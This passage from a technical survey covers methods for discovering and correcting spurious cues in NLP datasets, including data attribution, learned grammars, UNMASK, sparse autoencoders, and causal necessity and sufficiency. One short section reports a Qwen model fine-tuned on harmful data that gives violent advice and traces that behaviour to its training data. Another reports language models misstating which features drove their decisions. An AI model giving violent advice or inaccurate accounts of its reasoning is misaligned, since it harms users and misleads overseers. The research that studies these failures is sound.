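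### Highlighting tokens in the training data of text generators

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, developed something close to TFA for models that write text. They make two copies of the model and train each for ten steps on a text that the original model wrote, one copy to make the text more likely and the other to make it less likely. Then they compare the two copies on the training data. The score of a training token is

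|log p₊(token) − log p₋(token)|,

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the two copies give it. The method assumes that if training on passage A affects the model's output B, training on B will also affect A.

The method was tested on small GPT-2-type models. For a model's sentence about ancient Rome, the top-ranked training passage shared the phrase "centered on the city of Rome", which the method highlighted. For a battle story in the style of a 19th-century novel, the top passage came from that novel, and the highlights included "flag", "bullets" and several instances of "I". A reader might infer a first-person war story from these words, so token scores can hint at a style, but only through the words that typically go with it.

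The researchers then checked the choice of passages by training the model on them for one step and measuring how much the probability of the generated text changed. For literary style, the effect of their method grew from 98% with one passage to 471% with twenty, while that of BM25 grew only from 76% to 104%. On the Wikipedia data, BM25 was better with a single passage. These results fit the idea that a fact or phrase can come from one place, while a style comes from many examples together.

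Berdoz and colleagues did not establish that the highlighted tokens caused the model's output, because their retraining experiment on four generated texts removed whole passages rather than individual tokens. The method also needs two full passes over the training data, which they consider impractical for the largest models.

### Attribution to a concept

An influence function starts from one test example, with all its incidental words. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, argue that this biases the results toward examples that look like the test input on the surface. Their solution is to replace the test loss in the formula with a measure of how strongly a concept is active in the model. They represent the concept as a direction v in the model's internal activations a, and compute

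∇(v · a(x_test))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

In one test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned partly on harmful opinions gave violent advice about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. The researchers grouped the influential training data by theme. With ordinary influence functions, the themes included legal terms, tax relief and food. When they replaced the test loss with a direction for "evil", the main themes were oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, and most of the influence came from the harmful half of the data.

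They also retrained the models without the highest-ranked examples. On all four datasets, removing the examples ranked highest by the new method reduced the unwanted behavior more than removing those ranked highest by ordinary influence functions. Both methods took roughly 20 minutes for 1,000 training examples. A crude approximation, which only checks how strongly each training example activates the concept, took under a minute. It worked well when the training data resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed completely when they differed, for instance when the harmful training examples were mistakes in school mathematics.

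This is the most promising of the newer methods for abstract cues, because it has been applied to traits like "evil" that are not tied to any particular word. However, Kowal and colleagues tested it on character traits, not on spurious features of labelled data. To look for lexical overlap in the same way, a researcher would need a direction in the model that represents overlap, usually found by collecting examples with and without it.

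## Searching for patterns that nobody has named

Diagnostic tests such as HANS require someone to guess the cue in advance. Counting tokens with PMI or the z-test requires no guess, but it can find only words, not relations between two sentences. Several groups have therefore searched for patterns in pieces of grammar, sequences of word types, descriptions in English or features inside a language model.

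### Learning a grammar of the dataset

Friedman and colleagues use a context-free grammar, a set of rules that each replace a symbol with a word or with other symbols. For example, one rule might turn a noun phrase into an article and a noun, and another the noun into "dog". The researchers fix the number of symbols at 96 rather than writing the rules by hand, and a program learns a probability for each rule. A tree records the rules used to produce a text, and its probability is the product of theirs. The probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all the trees that could produce it. Training adjusts the rule probabilities to make the texts in the dataset as probable as possible, and the program then finds the most probable tree for each text.

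The program has no access to the labels at this stage, so a symbol has the same meaning in every class. The symbols have numbers instead of names, and a person has to work out what each one stands for.

When one tree covers two sentences, each leaf has one place for a word from the first sentence and one for a word from the second, and either place can be empty. For "A man walks" and "A tall woman walks", the leaves might be:

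- a/a and walks/walks, which copy a word;
- man/woman, which substitutes one word for another;
- (nothing)/tall, which inserts a word.

Let Z_s be 1 if an example's tree contains the complete branch s and 0 if it does not. The number of branches is roughly the number of words in the training data, so a program can check them all. It ranks them by mutual information with the label Y:

I(Z_s; Y) = Σ_z Σ_y p(y, z) log [ p(y, z) / (p(y) × p(z)) ], for z = 0 and 1 and every label y.

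Each logarithm is the PMI of one feature value and one label, so mutual information is an average PMI, weighted by how often each combination occurs. A branch that occurs only once therefore scores close to zero. Friedman and colleagues also add 1 to every count.

In the invented data about cats and dogs, the label carries 1 bit of information. The token "cat" in the premise gives no information about the label. The branch cat/cat gives 0.17 bits, because 45 of the 50 pairs that contain it are entailments. The last step of the method combines high-scoring branches that start from the same symbol and predict the same label. If one symbol produces both cat/cat and dog/dog, the combined feature gives 0.53 bits, the same as checking directly whether the animals match.

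### Patterns in reviews, captions and questions

In the IMDB reviews, one symbol in the grammar produced ratings in all their forms, including letter grades and half stars. Another produced people's names. Names such as Steven Seagal and Uwe Boll appeared in 174 reviews, 95.5% of them negative, while names such as Walter Matthau and James Stewart appeared in 751, 88.6% of them positive. A third produced lengths of time, such as "90 minutes" and "2 hours", which appeared in 1,412 reviews. Of these, 76.7% were negative, presumably because bored viewers mention how long a film lasted. All these cues consist of particular words, but the grammar groups them into categories that nobody had specified.

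In SNLI, the best features describe what the crowd workers did to the caption.

| Change from premise to hypothesis | Examples | Training pairs | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb replaced by an incompatible one | standing/sitting | 695 | contradiction, 92.6% |
| Subject replaced by an opposite or rival | man/woman, dog/cat | 1,235 | contradiction, 91.1% |
| Adjective added | "tall", "sad" | 1,945 | neutral, 72.1% |
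| Phrase added | "to work", "on vacation" | 1,411 | neutral, 71.4% |
| Verb copied | walking/walking | 1,326 | entailment, 68.4% |

Some of these changes justify the label. If the caption describes one man standing, a sentence that says he is sitting contradicts it. As with the counting tests, a person still has to decide which results are spurious.

Friedman and colleagues also ranked individual grammar rules, which don't have to contain any words. One rule combines a copied verb with a phrase that appears only in the premise, as when "walking down the street" becomes "walking". About 56% of the examples with this rule are entailments. The rule is more abstract than any branch in the table but predicts the label less well.

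The grammar represents lexical overlap in QQP as many separate matches, some of them on popular topics. When both questions mention the same popular topic, such as a third world war or Donald Trump, 82.9% of the pairs are paraphrases.

The QQP grammar also contains a pattern in which overlap between two questions predicts that they are not paraphrases. The program replaces rare words with a single marker, so "What is instagramtop.com?" and "What is bestmytest.com?" have identical trees. In 38 training pairs, both questions shared a whole template of this kind, and none of those pairs were paraphrases. This cue is abstract because any rare word can fill the gap, and it seems hard to guess in advance.

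### Whether classifiers use these patterns

The researchers fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on the same data, then compared their accuracy on validation examples where a feature appears with its usual label and on examples where it appears with a different one. The table gives some of BERT's results.

| Feature | Usual label | Accuracy with usual label | Accuracy with another label |
|---|---|---|---|
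| Incompatible verb (SNLI) | contradiction | 99.4% | 55.6% |
| Opposite or rival subject (SNLI) | contradiction | 96.9% | 61.5% |
| Added adjective (SNLI) | neutral | 94.4% | 69.2% |
| More general subject (SNLI) | entailment | 92.5% | 80.3% |
| Same popular topic (QQP) | paraphrase | 98.4% | 56.9% |
| Deleted word (QQP) | non-paraphrase | 85.4% | 86.8% |

Friedman and colleagues describe the trend as consistent for all features, but the last row is an exception. Some of the groups are also very small. Only 50 training pairs with an incompatible verb had another label, and the validation set was a quarter the size of the training set, so the 55.6% is probably based on about a dozen pairs. Unusual examples may also be harder for other reasons.

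To test this more directly, they edited SNLI examples so that a feature was present but its usual label was wrong. One edit put opposite adjectives on different nouns. For example, "Two black dogs splash around on the beach" does not contradict "The dogs are playing with a white ball". Among examples that BERT had originally classified correctly, they counted an error if any edited version made it predict the feature's usual label. They then tried two training methods that give more weight to examples a weaker model gets wrong. Just Train Twice (JTT) uses an ordinary, briefly trained BERT as the weaker model, while DRiFt here uses a simple classifier that sees only the grammar rules in each example.

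| Edit | Ordinary training | JTT | DRiFt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the subject more general ("man" to "person") | 21.8% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Add an adjective ("sad man") | 45.6% | 39.3% | 29.4% |
| Put opposite adjectives on different nouns | 71.1% | 69.7% | 68.7% |

DRiFt substantially reduced the first two kinds of error, so the grammar features can help correct a model as well as describe a dataset. DRiFt hardly affected errors on opposite adjectives, perhaps because the training data has few examples where this cue fails.

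A smaller experiment, done by hand, gives the clearest evidence about the adjectives. The researchers chose ten SNLI contradictions and wrote four control versions and one test version of each. BERT classified all 40 controls correctly but got 9 of the 10 test versions wrong. For instance, it predicted that "a dog running down a white path" contradicts "a black dog running down a path". The cue seems to be a pair of opposite adjectives, one in each sentence, whatever nouns they describe.

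### What the grammar adds, and where it fails

Much of the information in the SNLI features comes from how words align. If swapped subjects such as "man" and "woman" can appear anywhere in their sentences, the share of contradictions falls from 91% to 66%. If only the word in the hypothesis is considered, the share is 36%, barely above a third. Alignment makes little difference in QQP, where pairs that share a popular topic are paraphrases 82.9% of the time with alignment and 82.2% without it, so a program that counts pairs of words would do nearly as well there.

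Friedman and colleagues also compared the grammar with highlighting on two SNLI pairs that BERT got wrong. Integrated gradients marked five separate words in each pair. The grammar identified a phrase found in only one sentence of the pair, and deleting that phrase corrected both predictions. Two examples do not establish how often this would happen, but they illustrate how heatmaps of the input, or of training examples as in TFA, leave the reader to work out the pattern.

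The method is practical only for short texts. For sentences of m and n words, the computation grows with m³ × n³, so doubling the length of both sentences multiplies it by 64. The researchers kept only pairs where m × n was below 225, such as two sentences of 14 words each. These pairs made up about 80% of SNLI and 70% of QQP. A ten-word question with a hundred-word passage, as in BoolQ, would far exceed that limit.

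The grammar also assumes that one tree can describe both sentences. This works when the hypothesis is an edited caption, but not when the two sentences have very different structures. A branch can represent an added phrase, but it cannot represent some abstract cues, such as one sentence being one and a half times as long as the other.

### Sequences of words and word types

*GrASP* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) presents a program that searches for patterns of words and linguistic properties. The program tags every token with properties such as its dictionary form, part of speech, grammatical role and sentiment, and with more general terms for it, such as "food" for "pizza". A pattern is a short sequence of these tags that can skip a few tokens. In spam text messages, for instance, the pattern of a positive word followed by an article and a name matches both "awarded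 a SiPix" and "Free! Call The Mobile".

The program selects the tags with the highest information gain (also called mutual information) and combines them step by step into longer patterns. This keeps the search manageable, but it can miss a pattern whose parts predict nothing on their own, like the tokens in the cat and dog data.

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues applied it to 10,000 entailed and 10,000 contradictory hypotheses from SNLI. A noun followed by a form of "be" and a word for "outside" indicated entailment 97% of the time. Verbs with negative sentiment, such as "attack" and "stole", indicated contradiction 75.7% of the time. Another pattern grouped "lunch", "pizza", "picnic" and other food words. These patterns summarise many of the single-word cues that Gururangan and colleagues had found with PMI, and add some context. The program could not have found lexical overlap because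 it received only the hypotheses.

A second experiment used 20 Newsgroups, the collection of online posts in which Ribeiro and colleagues had found that a classifier relied on message headers. The task was to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and other religious topics. The program found 133 patterns that indicated one class at least 75% of the time. The researchers read them and judged 40 irrelevant to the task. Their examples are people's names, generic words such as "cheers", and punctuation, all of which are granular.

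They then removed every training post that matched any of the 40 patterns and trained a neural network on the rest. On posts from the same source, its accuracy was 80.0%, compared with 81.0% for a network trained on an equally large sample of unfiltered posts. On a religion dataset from another source, accuracy rose from 67.4% to 72.5%. This gain is about as large as the variation between training runs (standard deviations of 3 and 6 points), so the improvement is plausible but not certain.

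### Asking a language model what differs

A grammar or a set of tags limits a search to patterns that someone has built into the notation. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) searches over English sentences instead. Its system takes two groups of texts and returns descriptions that fit one group better than the other, such as "is longer in sentence length".

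First, GPT-3 reads five texts from each group and completes a sentence about how the groups differ. The system repeats this with different texts until it has 60 descriptions. Because five texts can easily mislead, a second language model, the verifier, then checks each description on 400 random pairs with one text from each group. The score of a description s estimates

CA(s) = P(people judge x₁ to fit s better than x₀),

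where x₁ comes from the group that s describes and x₀ from the other group. A description that does not distinguish the groups scores about 0.5. The system returns the five best.

The researchers tested this on 54 classification tasks for which people had already described one of the classes. Without additional training or a verifier, a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 produced a description similar to the human one for 7% of the tasks. Adding the verifier and training both models on hand-checked examples raised this to 61%, and a larger GPT-3 reached 76%. These figures measure how well the system describes the task itself, which is usually the most obvious difference between two classes. They don't show how often it would detect a spurious cue.

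The evidence on spurious cues consists of individual cases. The system compared entailed and contradictory hypotheses from MNLI and produced the description "contains a negative statement", the known negation cue. For a set of spam messages, it produced the description that spam has more hyperlinks. Zhong and colleagues then gave a spam classifier ten of their own harmless messages with links. The classifier labelled all ten as spam, but it labelled none as spam after they removed the links.

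The most abstract discovery concerned SUBJ, a dataset that many researchers had used to test whether a model can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. The system described the objective class as plot summaries and the subjective class as quotes from film reviews. The paper that introduced SUBJ confirms these sources, but researchers had overlooked them in several later papers. Friedman and colleagues reached the same conclusion with their grammar, which linked phrases such as "his wife" to the objective class and "the film" to the subjective one. The cue here is the source of the text rather than any single token, although particular words reveal it.

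Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, added a goal that the user writes, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs. For groups A and B, they define the validity of a description h as

V(h) = (average certainty that h is true of a text in A) − (average certainty that h is true of a text in B).

A description that clearly fits 40% of the texts in A and 10% of those in B has a validity of 0.3. The system discards descriptions that fail a significance test, and people can check the rest on held-out texts.

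To test the effect of the goal, the researchers generated 300 problems in which two groups differed in two ways. For example, one group might be mostly about sport and entirely in English, and the other mostly about art and entirely in French. If the goal is to compare topics, "is in English" is a wrong answer. The system was correct 12% more often when it received the goal. This should help users find artifacts, because they can ask for differences other than the one the labels are supposed to represent.

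Neither version was shown to recover lexical overlap. The MNLI experiment compared hypotheses without their premises, and a problem on spurious correlations in QQP in the 2023 collection compares individual questions instead of pairs. A researcher could give the system whole pairs, but the verifier would then have to judge overlap reliably. In the 2022 study, the verifier was less reliable than a simple rule even at checking whether a message contained a link.

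### Cues written as programs

*UNMASK* avoids this problem because each of its cues is also written as a line of Python. The language model may propose a cue for a vague or mistaken reason, but the code gives the same answer every time anyone runs it.

For MNLI, the search had five steps.

1. A language model read batches of examples without their labels and proposed 625 patterns.
2. A second model checked whether each program matched its description, and the first model rewrote the faulty ones. After the removal of duplicates, 172 patterns remained.
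3. A statistical test measured how strongly each pattern went with each label, with a correction for the number of tests. Patterns had to pass again on a separate part of the data, and the ten best went forward.
4. The researchers looked at examples where the pattern was present but its usual label was wrong, and checked whether the classifier still predicted that label unusually often.
5. GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The program confirmed that the pattern was gone, another language model checked the meaning, and the researchers measured the change in the classifier's prediction.

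The ten patterns included three versions of lexical overlap, negation in the hypothesis, and the length cue for neutral. Nine of the ten passed the last step for BERT, and six passed it for RoBERTa. Of these methods, this one recovers a known abstract cue most directly, because it produces a general rule about overlap instead of a collection of matching words. But MNLI's overlap and negation cues are well known, and the language model's training data probably included descriptions of them, so its success on MNLI is weaker evidence that it would find an equally abstract cue in a new dataset.

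The pattern with the strongest statistical link failed the test for both classifiers. It requires a word such as "always" in the premise and one such as "never" in the hypothesis, and it multiplies the odds of contradiction by about 10. *UNMASK* presents it as a cue in the data that the models do not use. However, removing it lowered the predicted probability of contradiction by 7.4 percentage points on average, nearly as much as removing negation (7.9 points). The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples.

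In a check of 100 examples rewritten by GPT-4o, 94 kept the correct label. When an example contained several patterns, GPT-4o tried to remove them together, so the measured change can exaggerate the effect of any one pattern.

The researchers compared *UNMASK* with PMI on CivilComments, a set of online comments labeled for toxicity and for the social groups they mention. The ten tokens with the highest PMI were all insults. The ten patterns from *UNMASK* included words for six of the eight groups, though it had no access to the group labels. The researchers then retrained BERT's final layer on data balanced by these cues and measured the model's accuracy on the combination of group and label where it performed worst.

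| Source of the cues | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 59.0% |
| PMI | 64.8% |
| PMI with the same statistical checks | 68.2% |
| *UNMASK* | 71.8% |

With a different way of correcting the model, PMI did better than *UNMASK* (69.3% to 66.0%), so the best search depends partly on how someone plans to use the results. Most of the CivilComments patterns are lists of words, so this comparison provides little evidence about relations or totals.

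*UNMASK* found more structural cues in RewardBench2, a collection of better and worse answers for testing models that score other models' responses. In one part of the benchmark, nine of the ten strongest patterns did not depend on particular words and mostly concerned length and formatting. In another part, none of the 95 candidates passed the statistical tests. That could mean this part has no surface cues, or that the language model did not propose the right ones. The experiment used no target model, so it shows only which patterns are in the data.

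### Features from inside a language model

A sparse autoencoder provides a list of candidate patterns without anyone having to propose them. It is a small network that rewrites a language model's internal activations x as a longer list of numbers a, and then reconstructs x from that list:

a = σ(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂a + b₂,

where σ is a simple nonlinear function. Training makes x̂ close to x while keeping most entries of a at zero. The entries that remain active often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as mentions of dogs or an academic tone.

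Movva and colleagues used this to explain labels. According to *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026), their method first converts each document into a list of autoencoder features. A statistical model such as LASSO, a regression that sets most weights to zero, then selects the features that best predict the label. Finally, a language model compares texts that strongly activate each selected feature with texts that do not, and describes the difference. This reverses the order in *UNMASK*, since the statistical model finds the correlation before a language model describes it.

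Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, look for correlations between any two features, with no label at all. They run each text through Llama 3.3 70B and an autoencoder with about 61,500 described features, and record which ones occur. They score a pair of features i and j by normalised PMI:

NPMI(i, j) = log [ p(i, j) / (p(i) × p(j)) ] / (−log p(i, j)).

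This score is 1 if the two always occur together and 0 if they are independent. Since related terms like "dog" and "pet" occur together in any dataset, the researchers keep only pairs whose descriptions have different meanings.

The features form nearly two billion possible pairs, and some will correlate by chance. For example, two features that each occur only once, in the same text, have an NPMI of 1, the maximum. Jiang and colleagues therefore had a language model check a sample of the results, and found that pairs from their method were more often real correlations than pairs from the alternatives they tried. A person still has to read the texts behind a pair to work out what it means.

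The first test of the method used planted correlations. Ten generated texts were added to 990 ordinary ones, with patterns such as Croatian text full of emojis or discussions of baseball rules in slang. The autoencoder features revealed these patterns. A language model asked directly for surprising correlations found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts. Language and tone are not single tokens, so this is good evidence that the method can find cues based on style or subject.

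The researchers then examined 10,000 examples from the data used to fine-tune Tulu 3, an open language model. Features for mathematics, lists and mathematical formatting in the prompts co-occurred with a feature for "hope" in the responses. The cause was a stock phrase, "I hope it is correct", in the answers to some mathematics problems. Tulu 3 had learned to use the phrase, especially when a problem had several parts and involved a character, and sometimes for programming problems too. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which comes from the same base model, never used it. The phrase is a granular feature triggered by abstract properties of the prompt.

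Researchers also use autoencoder features to remove spurious cues rather than find them. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) disables the features that best predict the cue, such as gender in a classifier that separates professors from nurses. Choosing those features requires training a separate classifier to recognise the cue, so researchers must already know what the cue is.

Jiang and colleagues did not test whether their method can find lexical overlap, and one of its steps would probably hide it. If a researcher recorded features separately for the premise and the hypothesis, as Jiang and colleagues did for prompts and responses, overlap would appear as the same feature on both sides, such as "dog" with "dog". The method keeps only pairs of features with different meanings, so it would discard these matches.

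## Cues a model should ignore and cues it needs

A correlation between a cue and a label doesn't determine how a model should treat the cue. In the review "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", a model should ignore the director's name, because changing the name wouldn't change the opinion. But the correct label for the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" depends on the word "not". A model has to use the word, although it will often be wrong if it predicts contradiction whenever the word appears.

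Researchers have called both film titles and negation words spurious cues. Joshi and colleagues argue that using one term for both hides a difference in how the correlations arise. A title such as "Titanic" may correlate with praise only because the people who collected the reviews searched for famous films and got mostly positive results. Negation, however, changes what a sentence means. Both causes can act together. In SNLI, "not" affects the meaning of a hypothesis, but workers also overused it when writing contradictions.

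### Necessity and sufficiency

Joshi and colleagues describe the difference with two probabilities from the theory of causation. Let X be a feature with the value x in a certain text, let c be the rest of the text, and let y be a label. Y(X = x) is the label the text would have if someone set the feature to x. The probability of necessity (PN) is

PN(x, y | c) = P( Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y | X = x, c, Y = y ).

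This starts from a text that has both the cue and the label. Someone replaces the cue with something else that fits, and PN is the probability that the correct label changes. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is

PS(x, y | c) = P( Y(X = x) = y | X ≠ x, c, Y ≠ y ).

The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the probability that adding the cue to a text that has neither the cue nor the label y would change the correct label to y.

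Both probabilities depend on the context, so Joshi and colleagues average them over many texts. "Titanic" usually doesn't affect the opinion in a review, but it does in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic". "Not" usually matters in a hypothesis, but it hardly matters in "The woman angrily remarked 'This will not work!'" if the premise is that the woman was happy.

"Spielberg" has a low probability of necessity (PN) and a low probability of sufficiency (PS), so it is irrelevant to the label. "Not" has a high PN for contradiction but is not sufficient for it. A sentence such as "the movie is brilliant" has a high PS for praise, because adding it to most reviews would make them more positive. Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 − PS. They admit that this definition is strict, since some context can undo the effect of almost any phrase.

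The word "not" is not sufficient for a contradiction in the everyday sense, but its PS could still be well above zero. Adding "not" to an entailed hypothesis usually produces a contradiction, while a neutral hypothesis usually stays neutral. Joshi and colleagues do not estimate the PS of "not". They need only the weaker claim that many texts with "not" have a label other than contradiction.

The researchers estimated PN on 20 examples. They used a language model to replace the cue with other words, then labelled the results themselves. PN was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for lexical overlap and 0 for punctuation. With so few examples, the difference between 0.8 and 0.7 means little, but both are far from 0.

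### Lexical overlap as a necessary cue

Word overlap, like negation, is a cue a model needs, because replacing a shared word usually changes the label. Joshi and colleagues start from the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor", which the premise entails, and replace one word of the hypothesis at a time.

| New hypothesis | Word replaced | Label |
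|---|---|---|
| The teacher paid the doctor | actor | neutral |
| The actor liked the doctor | paid | neutral |
| The actor paid the guard | doctor | neutral |
| An actor paid the doctor | the | entailment |

Replacing an overlapping word at random rarely produces a synonym, so the label usually changes and the probability of necessity (PN) is high. Overlap is not sufficient for entailment, since HANS contains thousands of pairs with complete overlap and no entailment.

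But the result depends on the choice of replacement. "The actor gave the physician money" shares fewer words with the premise and still follows from it. *UNMASK* relies on edits of this kind, and it describes overlap and negation as logically independent of whether one sentence implies another. The two descriptions are compatible, because the number of shared words does not make a sentence true, but in practice it is hard to change that number at random without changing what the sentence claims.

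Causal role and form are separate properties of a cue, so they give four combinations.

| | Irrelevant to the label | Necessary but not sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Granular | "Spielberg" in a review, "!!" after a hypothesis | "not" in a hypothesis |
| Abstract | length of a hypothesis, headings in an answer | lexical overlap |

Headings are a clear case of an abstract, irrelevant cue. *UNMASK* found that they help predict which factual answers in RewardBench2 count as better or worse, although a heading cannot make an answer true. Length is a less clear case, because padding a hypothesis with empty words leaves its label the same, but deleting "to catch a stick" from it can turn a neutral hypothesis into an entailed one.

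### How to confirm each kind of cue

A researcher can test an irrelevant cue by masking or replacing it. The correct label stays the same, so if the predictions change consistently, the model was wrong to use the cue. This test is much less useful for a necessary cue such as "not", because a good model should also change its answer when the word disappears. The researcher instead has to use examples that keep the cue but have a different correct label.

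HANS keeps word overlap high while the label changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* does the same for phrases in the hypothesis by having a language model rewrite only the premise. For the hypothesis "The boys are outside", the new premise has the boys jumping on a trampoline inside, which turns an entailment into a contradiction. In the original SNLI training data, every hypothesis with "nobody is" was a contradiction, but in the new test set only half of such hypotheses are contradictions. A model that sees only the hypothesis gives both versions of a pair the same answer, so it gets at most one right.

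The drawback, as with HANS, is that a new label requires new content, so a model may fail because of that content rather than because it relies on the cue.

*UNMASK* removes the cue and keeps the label, which works for both kinds of cue if the rewriting is good. Besides the drops for overlap and negation, shortening a long hypothesis lowered the predicted probability of the neutral label by 11 percentage points. All of these drops should be close to zero in a model that understood the sentences.

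The same test on sentiment classifiers found almost no effect. Removing words such as "terrible" or "superb" changed the predicted probability by an average of 0.7 points on IMDB and 0.3 points on SST-2. *UNMASK* concludes that the classifiers do not exploit these words as shortcuts. But the edits had to preserve the label, so they presumably expressed the same opinion in other words. The result therefore shows that the classifiers do not depend on one particular wording, but they may still use "terrible" when it is present.

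*Debiasing Multimodal Models via Causal Information Minimization* (2023) measures how sufficient a cue is for the model's answer, rather than for the correct label, in questions about pictures. A person in the picture is irrelevant to "How many trees are in the picture?", while the opening "Is the man" is necessary but not sufficient for an answer. The paper groups questions that share a feature and uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the model's answers are from an even distribution. With two possible answers, the divergence is 0 if the model gives each one half the time and log 2, about 0.69, if it always answers "yes". A high value suggests that the opening alone decides the model's answer, provided that the correct answers in the group vary.

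Asking a model which features drove its decision is less reliable than measuring their effects. In *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026), language models listed three features behind each decision, and the researchers compared the stated order with each feature's measured necessity and sufficiency. The average rank correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement. When Anthropic's Sonnet 5 recommended advisors, its stated order correlated at 0.57 with necessity and 0.27 with sufficiency.

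### Training on balanced data

Making an irrelevant cue independent of the label in the training data should be enough to stop a model from using it, but the model still has to learn how a necessary cue combines with the rest of the text. Joshi and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa-large on MNLI, using "!!" as the irrelevant cue and overlap as the necessary one.

The researchers added "!!" to the end of some hypotheses. For the balancing experiment, they split the examples into those with and without "!!" and made all labels equally common in each group. They did the same for premise-hypothesis pairs with high word overlap (more than 80% of the hypothesis words also appear in the premise) and low overlap (less than 20%). Then they trained a model on one group and tested it on both.

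The model's training group made little difference for "!!". But a model trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailments, even though overlap had not predicted the label in its training data.

Joshi and colleagues suggest that the two overlap groups require different knowledge. A high-overlap example may only require knowing that "the whole week" means "the entire week", while a low-overlap example may require knowing that someone who lives in northern Canada lives in a cold place. This is plausible, but it means the groups differ in much more than the cue. Because the researchers added the exclamation marks themselves, the "!!" groups differ in little else, so good transfer between them is unsurprising.

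Balancing can still help with a necessary cue, because it gives more weight to rare combinations such as double negation. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, training on the rewritten pairs made the model more consistent. However, training only on those pairs and their originals lowered its accuracy on ordinary SNLI examples from 89.4% to 84.1%. Mixing in an equal number of ordinary examples, newly sampled for each pass, kept accuracy at 88.4% without reducing the gain in consistency.

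### Erasing a cue from the model

Another way to stop a model from using a cue is to remove it from the model's internal representation of the text. Joshi and colleagues used iterative null-space projection, which repeats two steps. A linear classifier learns to detect the cue from the representation h, which gives a direction w of length 1. The method then replaces h with

h − (w · h)w,

so that this direction no longer carries any information. The steps repeat until a new classifier can no longer find the cue.

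Erasing "!!" had no significant effect on MNLI accuracy. After about 300 rounds, overlap was largely gone, and accuracy had dropped sharply on high-overlap pairs that are not entailments. Accuracy on all examples fell less. Joshi and colleagues explain that the model needs combinations of overlap with other features, and erasing overlap destroys those too. However, the representation has only 1,024 dimensions, and 300 rounds can remove a large part of it, so some of the lost information may have been unrelated to overlap.

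*UNMASK* used LEACE, a newer method that erases a linear feature in one step. Erasing the cues it had verified in MNLI, including overlap, negation and length, lowered BERT's accuracy by about 15 percentage points. On IMDB, where the cues were words of praise and criticism, accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. On CivilComments, a toxicity dataset where most of the cues were words for social groups, BERT's accuracy on its worst group rose from 59.0% to 65.4%. These results are roughly what the causal division predicts, since mentioning a group does not make a comment toxic. But the experiments erased several cues together, and worst-group accuracy is not comparable with overall accuracy.

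### Causal role or form

Comparing "!!" with overlap cannot show that causal role explains the results, because "!!" is both irrelevant and granular, while overlap is both necessary and abstract. The results could equally mean that abstract cues are harder to balance and erase, whatever their effect on the label.

Negation can show whether a cue's causal role or its form matters, because it is necessary, like overlap, and granular, like "!!". It should behave like overlap if causal role matters and like "!!" if form does.

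The erasure result for negation falls between the two. As the rounds continued, accuracy stayed much higher than it had for overlap, but eventually dropped suddenly. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports mixed results. Erasing negation from the sixth of BERT's twelve layers lowered accuracy on an inference task from 59% to 45.7%, but erasing it from the deeper layers raised accuracy slightly on average. The model was weak at the task to begin with, so neither result is strong evidence.

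Joshi and colleagues got clearer results by measuring how easily a linear classifier could detect each cue in RoBERTa-large after various kinds of training. Their measure was compression, which is higher when the model's representation allows a shorter description of which examples contain the cue. One of the training methods, subsampling, balances the data. The other three give more weight to examples where the cue does not give the right answer or to groups on which the model does badly.

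| Training method | "!!" | Negation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.6 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Subsampling | 10.2 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Product of experts | 42.9 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Debiased focal loss | 48.5 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Group DRO | 14.7 | 2.8 | 4.7 |

Three of the four methods made "!!" harder to detect, two of them by a large amount, but none did so for negation or overlap. Negation is granular, yet it behaved like overlap, which supports the explanation based on causal role. However, "!!" differs in other ways too: it is artificial, and it remained easier to detect than the natural cues even after subsampling.

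An experiment with artificial data avoids these problems by using the same granular cue in both roles. Each input was a sequence of ten symbols, and the cue was the presence of the symbol 2. In one task, the label was 1 if the first two symbols were identical, so the 2 was irrelevant. In the other, the label was 1 if either the first two symbols were identical or the sequence contained a 2, but not both, so removing the 2 always reversed the label. Joshi and colleagues gradually weakened the correlation between the 2 and the label in the training data. The 2 became harder to detect in the model when it was irrelevant, but stayed easy to detect when it was necessary, even with no correlation.

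This result, from a small LSTM, is the best evidence that a cue's causal role matters independently of its form, at least for what a model represents. No matching experiment uses an abstract, irrelevant cue such as length, and Joshi and colleagues did not test whether balanced training transfers between examples with and without negation. So the poor transfer between high-overlap and low-overlap examples could still be due to the cue's abstract form or to how different those examples are.

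### Is every correlation with a single feature spurious?

The causal division conflicts with the claim in *Competency Problems* that every simple correlation between one feature and the label is spurious. Joshi and colleagues reply that a model should depend on the word "not", and that doing so is a fault only if the model ignores the other words it needs.

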